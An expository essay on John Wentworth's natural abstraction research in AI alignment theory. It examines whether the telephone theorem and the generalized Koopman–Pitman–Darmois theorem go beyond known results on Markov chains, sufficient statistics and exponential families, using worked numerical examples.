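# Natural abstraction research and its debt to information theory and statistical physics

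## What does natural abstraction research claim, and which mathematics does it borrow?

Natural abstraction research is a branch of AI alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want. It examines everyday and scientific concepts such as "tree", "gear" or "temperature". Its central conjecture, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that the world can be described by small high-level summaries and that many different cognitive systems come to use the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, began the work around 2020 and has written most of it. He and his collaborators look for theorems that would imply parts of the hypothesis, and nearly all the tools in those theorems come from information theory, statistics and statistical physics.

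The programme's standard example is a rotating gear. Every atom in the gear jitters with heat, and no person, animal or machine tracks the jitter of any particular atom. But anyone can estimate the gear's speed of rotation from any small patch of metal, by averaging the velocities of the atoms there and dividing by the distance to the axis. A patch 2 cm from the axis that moves at 20 cm per second gives 10 radians per second, and so does a patch 5 cm out that moves at 50 cm per second. The speed of rotation can therefore be recovered from any patch, whereas the velocity of a single atom cannot be recovered from the far side of the gear. Similarly, the average energy of the particles in one corner of a gas is a very good estimate of the temperature of the whole.

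The argument that different minds will settle on the speed and ignore the jitter rests on the claim that distant parts of the world mostly do not affect one another predictably. A mouse fleeing a cat can use the cat's position and direction, but not the movement of each hair, because noise washes out such small effects before they reach the mouse. Any creature or machine in the mouse's place would need the same few facts.

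### Two hypotheses under one name

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) reviewed the programme in *Natural Abstractions* and checked their account of it with Wentworth. They split the hypothesis into two claims that readers often run together. The Universality Hypothesis says that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The Redundant Information Hypothesis is the mathematical claim that natural abstractions are functions of redundant or conserved information, such as the gear's speed. Either claim could be true without the other. Minds might converge because they share a history or a design rather than because of redundancy, and minds in a world full of redundant information might still summarise it in incompatible ways.

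The review breaks these claims down further, into a background claim and eight sub-claims.

| Label | Claim | In the case of the gear |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The universe abstracts well | A handful of numbers predicts most of what the gear does |
| 1a | Most cognitive systems learn subsets of one fairly small body of information | Some track speed, others mass or temperature; none tracks one atom's jitter |
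| 1b | The abstractions in use form a roughly discrete set | Speed and temperature belong to it; arbitrary blends of the two do not |
| 1c | General-purpose systems can learn all of them | A mind new to gears can pick up the concept when it needs to |
| 1d | Humans and machine-learning models both use them | An engineer and a trained network would both represent the speed |
| 2a | Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information | Any patch gives the speed |
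| 2b | Resampling or minimal latents capture redundancy mathematically | Redraw one patch at a time from the rest, again and again, and the speed survives |
| 2c | Most information is not redundant | Each atom's jitter is in one place only |
| 2d | Locality, noise and chaos are the reason for 2c | The jitter's effects become unpredictable a short way off |

Claim 1b matters more than its modest wording suggests. A system could in principle track only the product ω^α · T^β, where ω is the gear's rotational velocity, T is its temperature, and α and β are some pair of numbers. Varying α and β smoothly gives a continuous family of possible concepts, with nothing to single out any of them. All of these concepts are functions of redundant information. Claim 2a is that natural abstractions are functions of redundant information, but many such functions are not natural abstractions, so something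 further has to pick out speed and temperature. Chan and colleagues also report that Wentworth was less confident of 2b than of most of the other claims. This is important because much of the mathematics is in 2b.

Wentworth's own statements of the hypothesis divide it differently. In the 2021 post that introduced the project, he wrote that the information relevant far away from a system is "much lower-dimensional than the system itself", that these summaries are exactly the concepts humans typically use, and that a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn approximately the same ones. A year later, in the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he put convergence between minds first and human concepts second. The third part, which contained his own mathematics, was that abstractions come mostly from information relevant at a distance. He gave the example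 of a water bottle, which contains a mole of particles but whose position can be described with about six numbers. His slides *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* also list the singular values of a covariance, which measure the strength of linear dependence along separate directions. The first three are 598,000, 121 and 0.19, so a single direction carries almost all the linear dependence in that example, though one example cannot show how common the pattern is.

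The evidence for convergence between minds is uneven. Wentworth's favourite example is a baby who learns the word "apple" from one or two examples. By his rough count, there are about 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples, and a learner with no prior expectations would need on the order of 2^1,000,000 labelled images to find the right one. Babies must therefore start with strong expectations about which groupings words are likely to refer to. This is good evidence about humans but weaker evidence about minds in general, because humans share a brain design. Chan and colleagues make the same reservation about all evidence from human psychology. They also found that the evidence from artificial neural networks was mixed as of 2023. Researchers could often match the internal representations of separate networks, but Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had found that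 networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations of a mathematical task.

### From information at a distance to natural latents

The programme has changed its main definition several times, and the order matters for judging what each theorem was meant to do. Wentworth first treated an abstraction as the information about a system that remains relevant far away from it. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 6 April 2021) turned this idea into a project to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would find the abstractions in any environment and write them down in a standard form. Such a tool would make the hypothesis testable. The obvious way of computing information at a distance takes far too long for any realistic system, so much of the theory began as a search for a faster method.

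Two theorems date from the same year. Wentworth's post *The Telephone Theorem*, named after the children's game of whispered messages, concerns what information survives a long series of transmissions. His generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem connects small summaries with exponential families, a class of probability distributions that includes the normal distribution. Wentworth's update on the project, published about six months after the introduction, listed the telephone theorem among the main results.

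Wentworth's next definition did not use distance. He proposed to identify redundant information by resampling, or redrawing one variable at a time from its distribution given all the others and checking what information remains. In a later post he proposed minimal latents instead. A latent is an unobserved variable included in a model to explain the observed ones, as the temperature of a gas explains the energies of its particles. A minimal latent is, roughly, the smallest one that accounts for all the dependence among the observed variables. Both proposals were in circulation by March 2023, when Chan and colleagues published their review.

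In *The Lightcone Theorem*, Wentworth (2023) offered a replacement for the telephone theorem, which had been his main foundation for about a year and a half. The work now centres on the natural latent, a latent variable that explains the dependence among the observed variables and can also be worked out from each of them separately. After several posts on the idea, Wentworth (2024) took up a special case in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*. In the paper *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents who make the same predictions about an environment but explain them with different latents, and ask when one agent can be sure that its latents are functions of the other's.

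*Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, estimates that the field has between one and ten full-time researchers. Alongside natural latents, the entry lists Sam Eisenstat's condensation, a separate theory of concepts.

### The borrowed definitions

All of this work draws on a few standard notions, which one toy example can illustrate. Suppose a gear turns fast or slowly with equal probability, and a dial shows the correct speed 90% of the time. Logarithms are base 2, so the unit is the bit.

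Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X with probabilities p(x), the entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x). The gear's speed has an entropy of 1 bit. If the gear were fast 90% of the time, its speed would seldom be surprising, and the entropy would fall to 0.469 bits.

Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the information that one variable carries about another, measured in bits as the average drop in the entropy of X once Y is known: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). The uncertainty about the gear is 1 bit before anyone looks at the dial and 0.469 bits afterward, whichever speed the dial shows, so the mutual information is 0.531 bits.

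The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), measures how badly a distribution Q approximates the true distribution P. If P is 90/10 and Q is 50/50, the divergence is 0.531 bits. Swapping the two gives 0.737 bits, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The 0.531 bits matches the mutual information in the dial example because a reading of the dial moves an observer from 50/50 to 90/10, and mutual information is the average KL divergence between beliefs after the observation and beliefs before it. Equivalently, mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent. It is zero exactly when they are independent, which makes KL divergence a natural measure of error when independence holds only approximately.

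A second dial is also right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the first dial's. Both dials show "fast" with probability 0.41, well above the 0.25 expected if the dials were independent. When the gear is fast, that probability is 0.81, which is 0.9 × 0.9. The dials are therefore dependent, but conditionally independent given the gear's speed. Each dial provides 0.320 bits of information about the other, but none once the speed is known.

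A Markov chain is a sequence in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. Suppose a clerk writes down what the first dial shows, correctly 90% of the time. Gear, dial and note form a chain because, if the dial shows "fast", the note reads "fast" with probability 0.9, whatever the gear is doing. For any chain X → Y → Z, the data processing inequality states that I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), so processing the dial's reading cannot add information about the gear. Here the dial gives 0.531 bits about the gear and the note gives 0.320. If a second clerk sends a telegram based on the note, again with a 10% error rate, the telegram gives 0.198 bits. Information need not be lost at each step. If both clerks were perfect, the note and the telegram would each give 0.531 bits.

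A sufficient statistic is a function of the data that keeps all the information the data contain about a chosen target. Chan and colleagues write the condition as P(X|Y) = P(X|f(Y)), where X is the target, Y the data and f the statistic. Three independent dials have eight possible patterns of readings. Any pattern with two "fast" readings and one "slow" gives odds of 9 to 1 that the gear is fast, regardless of which dial disagrees. The number of "fast" readings is therefore sufficient, and it takes only four values. The full list of readings is also sufficient, but it includes unnecessary detail. A sufficient statistic is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic. The count is minimal because each of its values leads to a different probability that the gear is fast. A majority vote would be smaller still, but it is not sufficient because it doesn't distinguish three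 "fast" readings, which make a fast gear 99.9% likely, from two, which make it only 90% likely. The probability of the target given the data, P(X|Y), is always a minimal sufficient statistic, and Chan and colleagues use it as one in their proofs.

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables on one side of it independent of those on the other. In the chain of gear, dial, note and telegram, the gear and the note together form a blanket around the dial. If both are "fast", the probability that the dial showed "fast" is 0.988, whatever the telegram reads. If the gear and the note were unknown, a telegram reading "fast" would raise that probability from 0.5 to 0.82.

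The programme defines distance using blankets. On AXRP, Wentworth described the physical world as a vast graph of causes in which things interact directly only with what is near them in space and time. One can draw a series of nested surfaces around any object, and its influence must cross each surface in turn. Each surface is a blanket, the series is a Markov chain, and "far away" means far along that series. The surfaces need not be spheres, and the number crossed is not a physical length.

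### How to judge a borrowed theorem

Because these tools are so familiar, a result about abstraction may restate existing mathematics in new terms. One can check this by removing the interpretation, writing the premises and conclusion in standard notation, and comparing them with the nearest established theorem.

A result is a restatement if renaming its terms turns it into a known result. "A rumour never grows more informative about its origin as it spreads" restates the data processing inequality, as long as each teller hears only the one before. A corollary follows from a known result by a short deduction. For example, no rule for interpreting the dial can identify the gear's speed with certainty, because certainty would require 1 bit and the inequality limits any such rule to 0.531 bits. An extension proves a known result under wider conditions, perhaps by allowing a small error where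 the older theorem required exact independence. Setting the error to zero should then give the older theorem. A new theorem has no known equivalent, though this label is always provisional because someone may have proved the same thing decades ago in another field under another name.

The verdict on a statement is separate from whether anyone has proved it, but an unproved claim can only be a candidate for any of the four verdicts. In March 2023, Chan and colleagues gave formal proofs of the telephone theorem and the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, though some technical conditions for the second were still unsettled. The claims about resampling and minimal latents had only proof sketches.

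Restating a known theorem is useful because the theorem already has a checked proof, a precise list of conditions and, often, known counterexamples. Restatement can also raise a question that the theorem's first users had no reason to ask. For example, Wentworth's resampling procedure is essentially Gibbs sampling, a standard method for drawing random samples from a complicated distribution. Wentworth wants to know what information about the starting point lasts, whereas statisticians want the procedure to lose all of it as fast as possible. Restatement becomes a problem when nobody points out the overlap. Chan and colleagues criticised the programme for engaging too little with existing work, and recommended that researchers state which parts of a result are new and which reframe an old idea, so that readers who know the older field can follow.

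Novelty is a poor guide to whether a theorem supports the hypothesis. The world may not satisfy the theorem's premises, or its conclusion may leave out what the hypothesis is about. The data processing inequality holds even for a chain that loses no information, so it gives no reason to believe that most information fades with distance. The proofs had a similar gap for the claim that distant parts of a system interact through low-dimensional summaries. Wentworth once called this claim "basically proven", while adding that the proofs had not yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. Chan and colleagues replied that the dimension was the whole content of the claim.

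The gap is widest for the Universality Hypothesis. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked in 2022 which agents would share the natural abstractions, Wentworth answered that the mathematics did not yet cover the question. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper includes two agents, but it assumes that they have already converged on the same predictions. Showing that real minds end up with the same abstractions would require what Wentworth calls a selection theorem, a proof that evolution or training favours systems with a particular property. As of March 2023, Chan and colleagues knew of no selection theorem that implied universality in any form.

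## Does the telephone theorem go beyond known facts about Markov chains?

In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth illustrates his result with the example of measuring a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. The layers of air in between correspond to the children in the whispering game. An observer can correct for the predictable cooling of the air with distance, but not for small random air currents, which therefore destroy information.

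Let X₀ be the state of the toaster, and let X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on be the states of successive layers of air, each enclosing the last. Every layer has to be a Markov blanket, so that the sequence X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → … is a Markov chain. For each layer, define

fₜ(Xₜ) = P(X₀ | Xₜ).

The statistic fₜ(Xₜ) is the full list of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the toaster's possible states after seeing only layer t. The first part of the theorem is that fₜ(Xₜ) keeps everything layer t reveals about X₀, since P(target | data) is always a sufficient statistic. The second and more substantive part is that fₜ(Xₜ) converges as t grows, so observers at two very distant layers would almost always hold nearly the same beliefs about the toaster, however far apart the layers are.

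### Two proofs

Wentworth's argument starts from the data processing inequality, by which the mutual information Iₜ = I(X₀;Xₜ) can only fall or stay level as t increases. Iₜ cannot go below zero, so if it is finite at the start, it must approach some limit. Once Iₜ is close to that limit, it can fall only slightly further, so each later layer must pass on nearly all the information about the toaster that reached it.

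The step from information to beliefs uses an identity:

Iₜ − Iₜ₊ₖ = I(X₀; Xₜ | Xₜ₊ₖ).

The right-hand side is the information an observer who has seen the farther layer would still gain from the nearer one. The identity holds because the farther layer adds nothing for an observer who has seen the nearer one, so the two layers together provide only Iₜ. The same quantity is the average KL divergence between fₜ(Xₜ) and fₜ₊ₖ(Xₜ₊ₖ). It shrinks to zero as t grows, for any k, so beliefs at distant layers come to agree.

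Suppose, for example, that the state is two independent fair bits, and that each layer copies the first bit perfectly but flips the second with probability 0.1. The second bit at layer t matches its starting value with probability q = (1 + 0.8ᵗ)/2. The surviving information is 2 − h(q) bits, where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q.

| Layer | Chance that the second bit matches its starting value | Information about the start (bits) |
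|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2 |
| 1 | 90% | 1.53 |
| 2 | 82% | 1.32 |
| 5 | 66.4% | 1.08 |
| 10 | 55.4% | 1.01 |
| Limit | 50% | 1 |

The chain loses 0.071 bits between layers 5 and 10. Pinsker's inequality, a standard bound on differences in probability in terms of KL divergence, then implies that observers at the two layers can differ by at most 0.156 on average in the probability they give to the event they disagree about most. The actual average is 0.146.

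The theorem also has a proof that makes no use of mutual information. It is a derivation from textbook probability theory and does not come from Wentworth's posts. By the Markov property, an observer who has seen layer t learns nothing more about the toaster from the layers beyond it, so

P(X₀ | Xₜ) = P(X₀ | Xₜ, Xₜ₊₁, Xₜ₊₂, …).

This means that fₜ also describes the beliefs of an observer who sees layer t and everything outside it. Moving from fₜ to fₜ₊₁ removes layer t from what that observer sees. The probability of any event given the smaller body of evidence is the average of its probabilities given the larger one. Probabilists call a sequence with this property a reverse martingale. Lévy's downward theorem implies that such a sequence of probabilities converges to P(X₀ | 𝒯), where 𝒯 is the tail of the chain, meaning the information one can compute from the layers beyond t, no matter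 how large t is.

This second proof is slightly stronger than the first. It works even when the starting information is infinite, as when each layer copies a real number exactly. It also shows that beliefs converge along almost every run of the chain, whereas the first proof shows only that large differences become rare. Neither proof gives a rate of convergence. This matters for any finite system, because the information may take ten layers to level off or ten billion.

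On this derivation, the telephone theorem is a corollary. It assumes only a Markov chain, and its conclusion follows in a few lines from either of two standard results. A reader who posted an "uncharitable summary" under Wentworth's post called the mathematics "pretty tautological", while admitting that the proof had not been trivial to follow. That description fits the first part of the theorem but is too harsh on the second, which needs a proof, although probabilists had one long before 2021.

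### What was new in 2021?

*Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update* (2021) recounts how Wentworth reached the theorem through a separate lemma. He first tried linear approximations to chaotic systems, but gave them up because nobody can tell from a small region what information chaos will destroy. He then proved that if two variables, M₁ and M₂, carry exactly the same information about a third, some function of M₁ must always equal some function of M₂, and that shared value must carry all of that information. He calls this equality a deterministic constraint. In the whispering game, for example, the length of the original message survives perfectly only if every message is exactly as long as the one before. He set the lemma aside as a dead end because it seemed useless for noisy systems. Two and a half months later, while looking at a diagram of nested blankets, he realised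 that mutual information must level off as one moves outward, which is the condition the lemma requires.

The lemma restates what information theorists call the double Markov property, which Imre Csiszár and János Körner set as an exercise in their textbook *Information Theory* (1981).

Statistical mechanics describes a gas in equilibrium by its conserved quantities, such as energy, because these are what last over time. In the project update, Wentworth made the more ambitious claim that physicists used this approach only for the time direction, and that the telephone theorem extended it to any direction, including outward through space. But neither proof depends on t being time, so the extension requires no new mathematics. Physicists had also studied the spatial case. In 1969, Oscar Lanford and David Ruelle published work on "observables at infinity", the spatial counterpart of the tail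 𝒯. These are quantities that one can compute from the part of an infinite system outside any finite region, however large. One example is the overall direction of magnetisation in an idealised infinite magnet.

For some chains, the older theory gives a much more specific answer than the telephone theorem. If a chain has finitely many states and the same transition probabilities at every step, the only information that lasts is which closed group of states the chain ends up in and, if that group has a cycle, the chain's position in it. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 or $3, with equal probability, bets $1 at a time on a fair coin, and stops at $0 or $4. The only lasting information is whether the gambler went broke. A gambler who went broke started with $1 with probability 3/4, so this information carries 0.189 bits about the starting sum.

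One reader of the update suggested a different precursor to the theorem, excess entropy, which is the information that the whole past of a process shares with its whole future. Excess entropy and the telephone limit are related, but neither determines the other. If the two-bit chain runs as a process in time, its excess entropy is 1.53 bits, because the measure includes everything that passes from one step to the next. The telephone limit is 1 bit, because about half a bit of what passes at each step soon disappears.

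### Perfectly conserved or completely lost?

Wentworth's summary in the same update, that all information is "either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run", makes the theorem sound stronger than it is. The two-bit chain fits this summary, but the gambler example does not, because the final outcome preserves only a fraction of the information about the starting sum.

Suppose that, in the previous section's example of the dial and clerks, the first clerk copies the dial's reading with an error rate of 1%, the second copies the first clerk's note with an error rate of 0.1%, and each later clerk is ten times as careful as the one before. Of the dial's 0.531 bits about the gear's speed, 0.503 remain in the limit, and notes far down the line are right about 89% of the time, compared with 90% for the dial. The loss per step must go to zero, but the information that remains can level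 off anywhere between zero and the original amount.

Successive notes in this example are never certain to agree, so no exact deterministic constraint holds at any finite step. In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth calls this problem "The Big Loophole" and illustrates it with pieces of string. Someone cuts two strings to match the length of an original and throws the original away, then repeats the process with each new string. Each cut has its own random error. If the standard deviation of a single error is 1 cm, the average length at layer n differs from the original by an error with standard deviation √((2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ) cm. This is 0.71 cm for the first pair of strings and stays below 1 cm at every layer. The average tends to change less with each layer, typically by about 0.02 cm between the tenth and the eleventh, but it never repeats exactly. If each string were instead used to cut only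 one new string, the errors would accumulate, reaching a standard deviation of 10 cm after 100 cuts.

Wentworth suspected that constraints that appear only in the limit always involve an average of this kind. The increasingly careful clerks are a counterexample, because each copies a single note without averaging anything.

fₜ need not satisfy an exact constraint even where one exists. The first bit in the two-bit chain never changes, but an observer is 55.4% confident about the second bit at layer 10 and only 54.3% confident at layer 11, so f₁₀ and f₁₁ are never equal. Because fₜ separates all four states at every finite layer, a search for the exact minimal sufficient statistic would never show that only the first bit matters in the end.

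This weakens the practical case for the theorem. Computing the distribution of one part of a large model given another part is #P-complete in general, and #P-complete problems are counting problems believed to be even harder than NP-complete ones. Wentworth hoped to look instead for pairs of functions with f(X) = g(Y), since that requires solving equations rather than evaluating enormous integrals. This search makes sense where exact constraints exist, but where they hold only in the limit, the function the theorem supplies is P(X₀ | Xₜ), the same distribution that was too hard to compute. Chan and colleagues also thought the theorem was much narrower than Wentworth's summary suggested. The writer of the "uncharitable" comment guessed that Wentworth wanted to replace these conditional probabilities with quantities such as pressure, volume or message length, but had no idea how one would find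 them in a general system.

### How large is the summary?

The natural abstraction hypothesis requires a small summary as well as convergence, but the theorem doesn't limit the summary's size. If each layer copies the one before it exactly, both proofs still hold, but fₜ(Xₜ) identifies X₀ with certainty at every layer, so the summary is as large as the thing it summarises. If the state has 100 independent bits, and 60 of them never flip while the rest keep flipping at random, the limit is 60 bits.

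Wentworth's example of a gas shows where small summaries do come from. In *The Telephone Theorem*, the blankets are snapshots of all the molecules at successive times. He argues that only energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box matter for long-term prediction, because chaotic collisions quickly amplify quantum uncertainty. The argument needs this uncertainty, because in a perfectly isolated gas that obeyed classical mechanics, each exact snapshot would determine all the others and the mutual information would never fall. An observer who recorded the molecules only to limited precision would soon lose information, but such blurred snapshots need not form a Markov chain, since an earlier one may contain information that the latest one lacks. The short list of surviving quantities thus depends on facts about noise and conservation in gases that the theorem does not supply.

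Wentworth called low dimension "basically proven" in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), assuming his proofs held up. He thought the claim was probably true in any world with local laws like ours.

Chan and colleagues objected that the dimension was the whole point of the claim, and the copying chain shows that they are right. Appealing to local laws does not answer the objection, because a row of perfect copiers is as local as any system can be. Chan and colleagues added that not every mathematical structure has small summaries, so their existence is a claim about our universe and may be better suited to empirical tests than to proof.

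Wentworth largely accepted this. He said he had been overexcited at the time and had made too strong a claim. Intuitions from physics had led him to treat "deterministic constraint" as though it implied "low-dimensional" in practice. He now thought that he couldn't demonstrate this implication to others, at least, and that it was arguably not true in general.

The "uncharitable" comment also raises a problem with which end of the chain the summary describes. The theorem is about predicting the toaster from further and further away, whereas an abstraction of a toaster should be a summary of the toaster from which one can predict distant things. Mutual information is symmetric, so the same amount of information survives either way, but the summaries are different functions. In the string example, the far-end summary is the average length of thousands of strings, while the near-end summary is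 the length of the one original. In general, the near-end summary is P(Xₜ | X₀), the forecast of layer t given the toaster. One can always compute the next layer's forecast from it, so the near-end summary can only lose detail with distance, but again it need not become small.

### The choice of blankets

Each application of the theorem starts from a particular sequence of nested blankets. Their spacing doesn't affect the limit, since skipping every second blanket leaves it unchanged. Their shape often doesn't matter either. Suppose one person draws spheres around a toaster and another draws cubes, with each cube fitting between one sphere and a larger one. The spheres and cubes together form a single Markov chain, so both sequences have the same limit.

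The direction in which the blankets advance affects which information they capture. Filan's example on AXRP was a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Suppose the first points north and the second south. Blankets that are vertical planes, each farther north than the last, intercept the cartoon but miss the heart rates. Planes that advance southward intercept only the heart rates, and nested spheres around the house intercept both signals. Wentworth accepted that different blankets may give different abstractions. His later construction, based on resampling, aims to produce one summary that works for every sequence of blankets.

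The layers in a sequence may also not be Markov blankets. In ordinary conversation, a listener who has forgotten a message can ask the speaker to repeat it, so information can disappear from the listener's memory and return later. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the listener's memory alone is not a Markov blanket. To call something a Markov blanket is to claim that it accounts for every route by which the two sides affect each other, and the speaker's memory is a second route.

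Cognitive scientists and philosophers have a related dispute about what Markov blankets are. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, a theory of how living things maintain themselves, uses them to describe the boundary between an organism and its surroundings. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg and colleagues objected that work on this theory conflates statistical blankets with physical boundaries. A statistical blanket is a feature of a model and depends on which variables the modeller chooses, whereas a physical boundary, such as a cell membrane, should exist whatever model anyone uses. They argued that inferring a physical boundary from a statistical blanket requires additional philosophical assumptions.

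The telephone theorem needs only the statistical idea, and Wentworth does not treat his blankets as the edges of objects. On AXRP he said that nothing in fundamental physics marks the boundary between an agent and its environment. He said the boundary is an abstraction, which a theory of abstraction should help explain.

The dispute bears more directly on Wentworth's claim that abstractions belong to the world. A reader of the project update worried that human choices about how to model an environment might bias the abstractions researchers find in it. Wentworth replied that information at a distance is "more a property of the universe than of the observer", and compared it to the conservation of energy. The comparison is reasonable once someone has fixed the causal graph and the sequence of blankets. But the northward planes, the southward planes and the spheres give three different accounts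 of what information survives far from the house with two antennas, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one of them.

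## Does a small summary force an exponential-family distribution?

The telephone theorem does not limit the size of the summary that survives at a distance. Wentworth's other 2021 theorem, the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, shows that if a small summary exists, the probability distribution behind it must be an exponential family. The original version dates from the 1930s.

### Exponential families

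A family of distributions is a set with one member for each value of a parameter θ, such as the normal distributions with every possible mean and variance. The family is exponential if one can write the probability, or probability density, of an observation x as

P(x | θ) = h(x) · exp(f(θ)·g(x)) / Z(θ).

Here g(x) is a fixed list of numbers computed from the observation, and f(θ) is a list of the same length computed from the parameter. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The function h(x) is positive and does not depend on θ, while Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

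For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², g(x) is (x, x²) and f(θ) is (μ/σ², −1/(2σ²)). The probabilities of independent readings multiply, so their exponents add, and anyone estimating μ and σ² needs only the sum of the readings, the sum of their squares and the number of readings. These three numbers are enough however many readings there are. For example, the readings 2, 4 and 9 have a sum of 15 and a sum of squares of 101, and so do 1, 6 and 8, so both sets support the same conclusions about the mean and variance.

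The Cauchy distribution looks like a normal distribution with much heavier tails. Its density is proportional to 1/(1 + (x − θ)²), where θ is the centre. If the readings come from a Cauchy distribution, 2, 4 and 9 are 6.5 times as probable with the centre at 4 as with the centre at 6, while 1, 6 and 8 are 6.5 times as probable with the centre at 6 as with the centre at 4. Both sets have the same two totals, so the totals are no longer enough, and no other short list of totals would be. The probability of the readings, as a function of θ, is a constant divided by a polynomial, and the real parts of the polynomial's complex roots are the readings themselves. A summary can therefore leave out only the order in which the readings arrived.

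### The theorem of the 1930s

Georges Darmois, Bernard Koopman and Edwin Pitman independently found that this contrast is general. Suppose independent readings all come from the same distribution and certain regularity conditions hold. If a sufficient statistic keeps the same number of components as readings accumulate, the family must be exponential. The converse is immediate, because the total of g(x) over the readings is such a statistic. Koopman (1936) published his version as *On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*, and Führer (2019), in *Exponentielle Familien, Suffizienz und das Theorem von Darmois-Koopman-Pitman*, analyses all three papers along with preliminary work by Ronald Fisher.

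The reason is easiest to see with two readings and a summary G(x₁, x₂) that is a single number. Let λ(x, θ) be the logarithm of P(x | θ)/P(x | θ₀) for a fixed reference value θ₀. If G is sufficient, it determines λ(x₁, θ) + λ(x₂, θ) for every θ. If we change x₁ slightly and adjust x₂ to keep G the same, this sum must also stay the same for every θ, so the ratio of λ's slopes at x₁ and x₂ cannot depend on θ. This is possible only if λ(x, θ) = a(θ)g(x) + c(θ), which is the exponential form.

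The argument relies on derivatives, and according to *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971), Pitman and Koopman both assumed a density that was differentiable in the observation and in the parameter. The theorem needs some such condition because otherwise a single number could store any amount of data. For example, one can interleave the digits of 0.123 and 0.456 to get 0.142536, then recover both numbers from it. A reader of Wentworth's post raised this problem, and Wentworth replied that his proof assumed differentiability. The theorem therefore limits the number of components in a smooth summary, not the number of bits. Discrete data need separate treatment. Jeffreys (1960), in *An extension of the Pitman–Koopman Theorem*, covered discrete parameters and observations, but still had to assume what he called a solubility condition.

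The range of possible observations must also stay the same for every θ. Suppose molecules are spread uniformly along a tube that is closed at one end and has unknown length θ. The position of the molecule farthest from the closed end is sufficient by itself, however many molecules there are, but the family is not exponential. Wentworth left this condition out of his post and accepted the correction when a reader pointed it out. The condition matters for abstraction because a container's size determines which positions are possible, and the volume of a gas is one of his examples of information that lasts.

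Cook (2020) recounts in *Sufficient statistic paradox* that the statistician Persi Diaconis saw a paradox in the theorem. Exponential families are a restricted class, and modern statistics deals with far richer ones. For the natural abstraction hypothesis, the theorem implies that exact summaries of fixed size will be rare if most of the world's distributions are not from exponential families.

### From independent readings to sparse networks

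Parts of a real system are seldom independent, even once the relevant parameters are known. Wentworth (2021), in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, replaced independence with sparsity, the condition that each variable interacts directly with only a few others. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be continuous variables arranged in a directed network, with each Xᵢ depending directly on its parents, pa(i), and on a parameter Θ. If a D-dimensional statistic G(X) keeps everything the variables reveal about Θ, then

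P(X | Θ) = exp(f(Θ)·Σ gᵢ(Xᵢ, X_pa(i))) / Z(Θ) × Π P(Xᵢ | X_pa(i), Θ₀) × Π P(Xⱼ | X_pa(j), Θ).

The sum and the first product run over the ordinary variables i, and the second product runs over a set of exceptions j. For the ordinary variables, Θ enters only through f(Θ), which has at most D components. The factors for the exceptions can depend on Θ in any way.

Leon Lang formally proved a version of the theorem for the review by Chan and colleagues. His version lets the factors be functions of any small groups of neighbouring variables, so it also covers undirected networks, such as a model of a magnet in which each atom interacts with the atoms next to it.

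The proof extends the argument about slopes. It treats the values of log P(X | Θ) minus log P(X | Θ₀), for every Θ, as one long vector. A small change in any variable moves this vector in some direction. If D numbers determine the vector, these directions together span at most D dimensions, so there is a set of at most D variables whose directions span the same space. In a sparse network, those variables' directions depend only on the variables themselves and their neighbours. When all of these are held fixed, the remaining variables can move the vector only within that space, whatever values they take. This restriction gives the exponential form, except in factors that involve the variables held fixed, which it does not constrain.

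For example, nine normally distributed measurements of an unknown length and one Cauchy measurement have a two-dimensional sufficient statistic, made up of the sum of the nine (if their variance is known) and the Cauchy measurement. The Cauchy measurement is an exception. Among independent variables there can be at most D exceptions, where D is the dimension of the summary. In a network where each variable has at most k others in its Markov blanket, Wentworth puts the number below k²D. In a circuit of two-input logic gates, with each output feeding two further gates, k is 6. A system of a million continuous variables with the same pattern of connections and a ten-dimensional summary would have fewer than 360 exceptions. But if one variable has most of the others in its Markov blanket, nearly every variable could be an exception, and the theorem would be almost useless.

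The theorem relies mainly on sparsity, meaning that each variable depends directly on only a few others. Suppose an instrument measures a length with a random, unrecorded noise level that stays the same throughout a session. Given the true length, the probability of a set of normal readings depends only on their sum and the sum of their squares, so two numbers are enough to summarize any number of readings. Yet the family is generally not exponential. The theorem doesn't apply because every reading carries information about the noise level, which makes each reading depend directly on all the others. The forum post *KPD is a weak obstruction* argues more broadly that the classical theorem assumes too much independence. It constructs models in which the data are dependent but their order is irrelevant. These models have small summaries, and some follow power laws instead of exponential forms.

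### An extension, with older relatives

Statisticians had been relaxing the classical assumptions for decades before 2021. Edward Barankin and Ashok Maitra published generalizations of the theorem in 1963. *Minimum sufficient statistics for a sequence of independent random variables* (Zhuravlev, 1966) connected minimal sufficient statistics with the density functions of such a sequence. Wentworth's version for independent variables with different distributions may overlap with this work, although his bound on the number of exceptions makes the comparison less direct.

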